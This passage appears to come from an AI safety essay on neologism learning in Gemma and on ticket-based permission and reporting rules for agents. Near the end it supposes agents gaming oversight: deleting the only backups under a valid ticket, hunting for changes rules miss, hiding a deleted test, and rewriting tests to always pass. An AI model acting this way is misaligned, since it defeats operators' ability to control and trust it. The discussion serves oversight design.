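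A larger test followed in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). The team trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, with 2,100 examples for each. They measured how far each word moved Gemma's answers from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. On average, the words covered 92% of the distance.

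The team also asked Gemma what each new word meant, had a second model condense the replies into a written instruction, and tested whether that instruction had the same effect as the word. These descriptions covered 83% of the distance on average, while the first single-word synonym that Gemma offered covered 25%. This result partly supports an objection that the position paper tries to answer, that existing words are enough if one uses more of them. Hewitt and his co-authors reply that life would be awkward without a short word like "house". That is true of conversation, but a safety case has room for a long description.

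But a description can produce the right behaviour without conveying the concept. For the word trained on wrong answers, the resulting instruction was to produce random words, misspellings and cut-off sentences. It covered 127% of the distance, more than the training examples did, probably because nonsense also counts as wrong. A person who read it would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent answer with a false date as wrong in the same sense. The description works on the model, but the test doesn't show that it would help a person classify new cases.

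Some of Gemma's synonyms made little sense to people. It gave "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini, another model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. This is a small example of two models agreeing on a meaning that people don't share, although both models come from Google and may have similar training. An assessor who read "lack" in one model's explanation and confirmed it with the other would still not know what the word meant.

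New words are also defined by finite examples, so Goodman's riddle applies to them too. In *Concept Tokens* (2026), a learned word for the Eiffel Tower worked well in questions, analogies and jokes, because the model already had the concept. A learned word for a fictional tower in Montevideo conveyed the general idea, but the model was inconsistent about whether the tower was in Montevideo or Buenos Aires. A new word for a project's authorised scope might likewise convey that the project is restricted but not exactly which folders are off limits. Familiar words also have a practical advantage. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation on average.

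These words are best suited to describing and controlling behaviour. They reach a model through its input, so they don't identify a state that guides the model when the word is absent. A monitor for deception would need to identify such a state.

### Working languages between communities

People often cooperate without sharing concepts. The historian of science Peter Galison compared the physicists and engineers who worked together on radar and particle detectors to cultures that trade despite having different languages. Such groups can agree on rules of exchange even if they attach quite different meanings to the goods. Galison called the places where they meet trading zones. The radar teams developed a simplified shared language with terms such as "equivalent circuits", which the physicists understood through field theory and the engineers treated as an extension of their usual radio methods.

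Operators could do something similar for permissions by requiring every change to have a ticket that names the folder, the approver and an expiry date. The operators understand a ticket as a record of a decision and of who is responsible for it, while the agent may treat it only as a condition that has to hold before a command will run. Both can still tell whether a valid ticket covers a given change, and an assessor can check this for thousands of changes without settling what the agent means by "authorised". The safety claim then becomes "the agent makes no change without a valid ticket", which requires very little agreement between the operators and the agent.

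The narrower wording leaves things out. A ticket to free up storage may cover the folder that holds the only backups, and an agent that deletes them has followed the rule but done something no operator wanted. Local languages between people have the same weakness. In the early days of MRI, surgeons once saw a lesion where an engineer would have recognised an artefact of how staff were using the machine. It took someone who understood both surgery and physics to notice the mistake. Tickets need similar supervision from people who know what the rule is for and can rewrite it when it fails. The analogy with trade is imperfect, because trading partners usually both want the exchange to continue, whereas a badly trained agent may gain by finding changes that the rule doesn't cover.

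A rule for honest reporting could require the agent to list every test it added, changed or deleted. An assessor can compare the list with the old and new versions of the test suite, so the agent can no longer conceal the deleted test by making a true statement about the remaining ones. The agent could still rewrite the test so that it always passes, and truthfully list it as "changed". The operators would have to read the new test to discover this, but they would know from the list which test to read.
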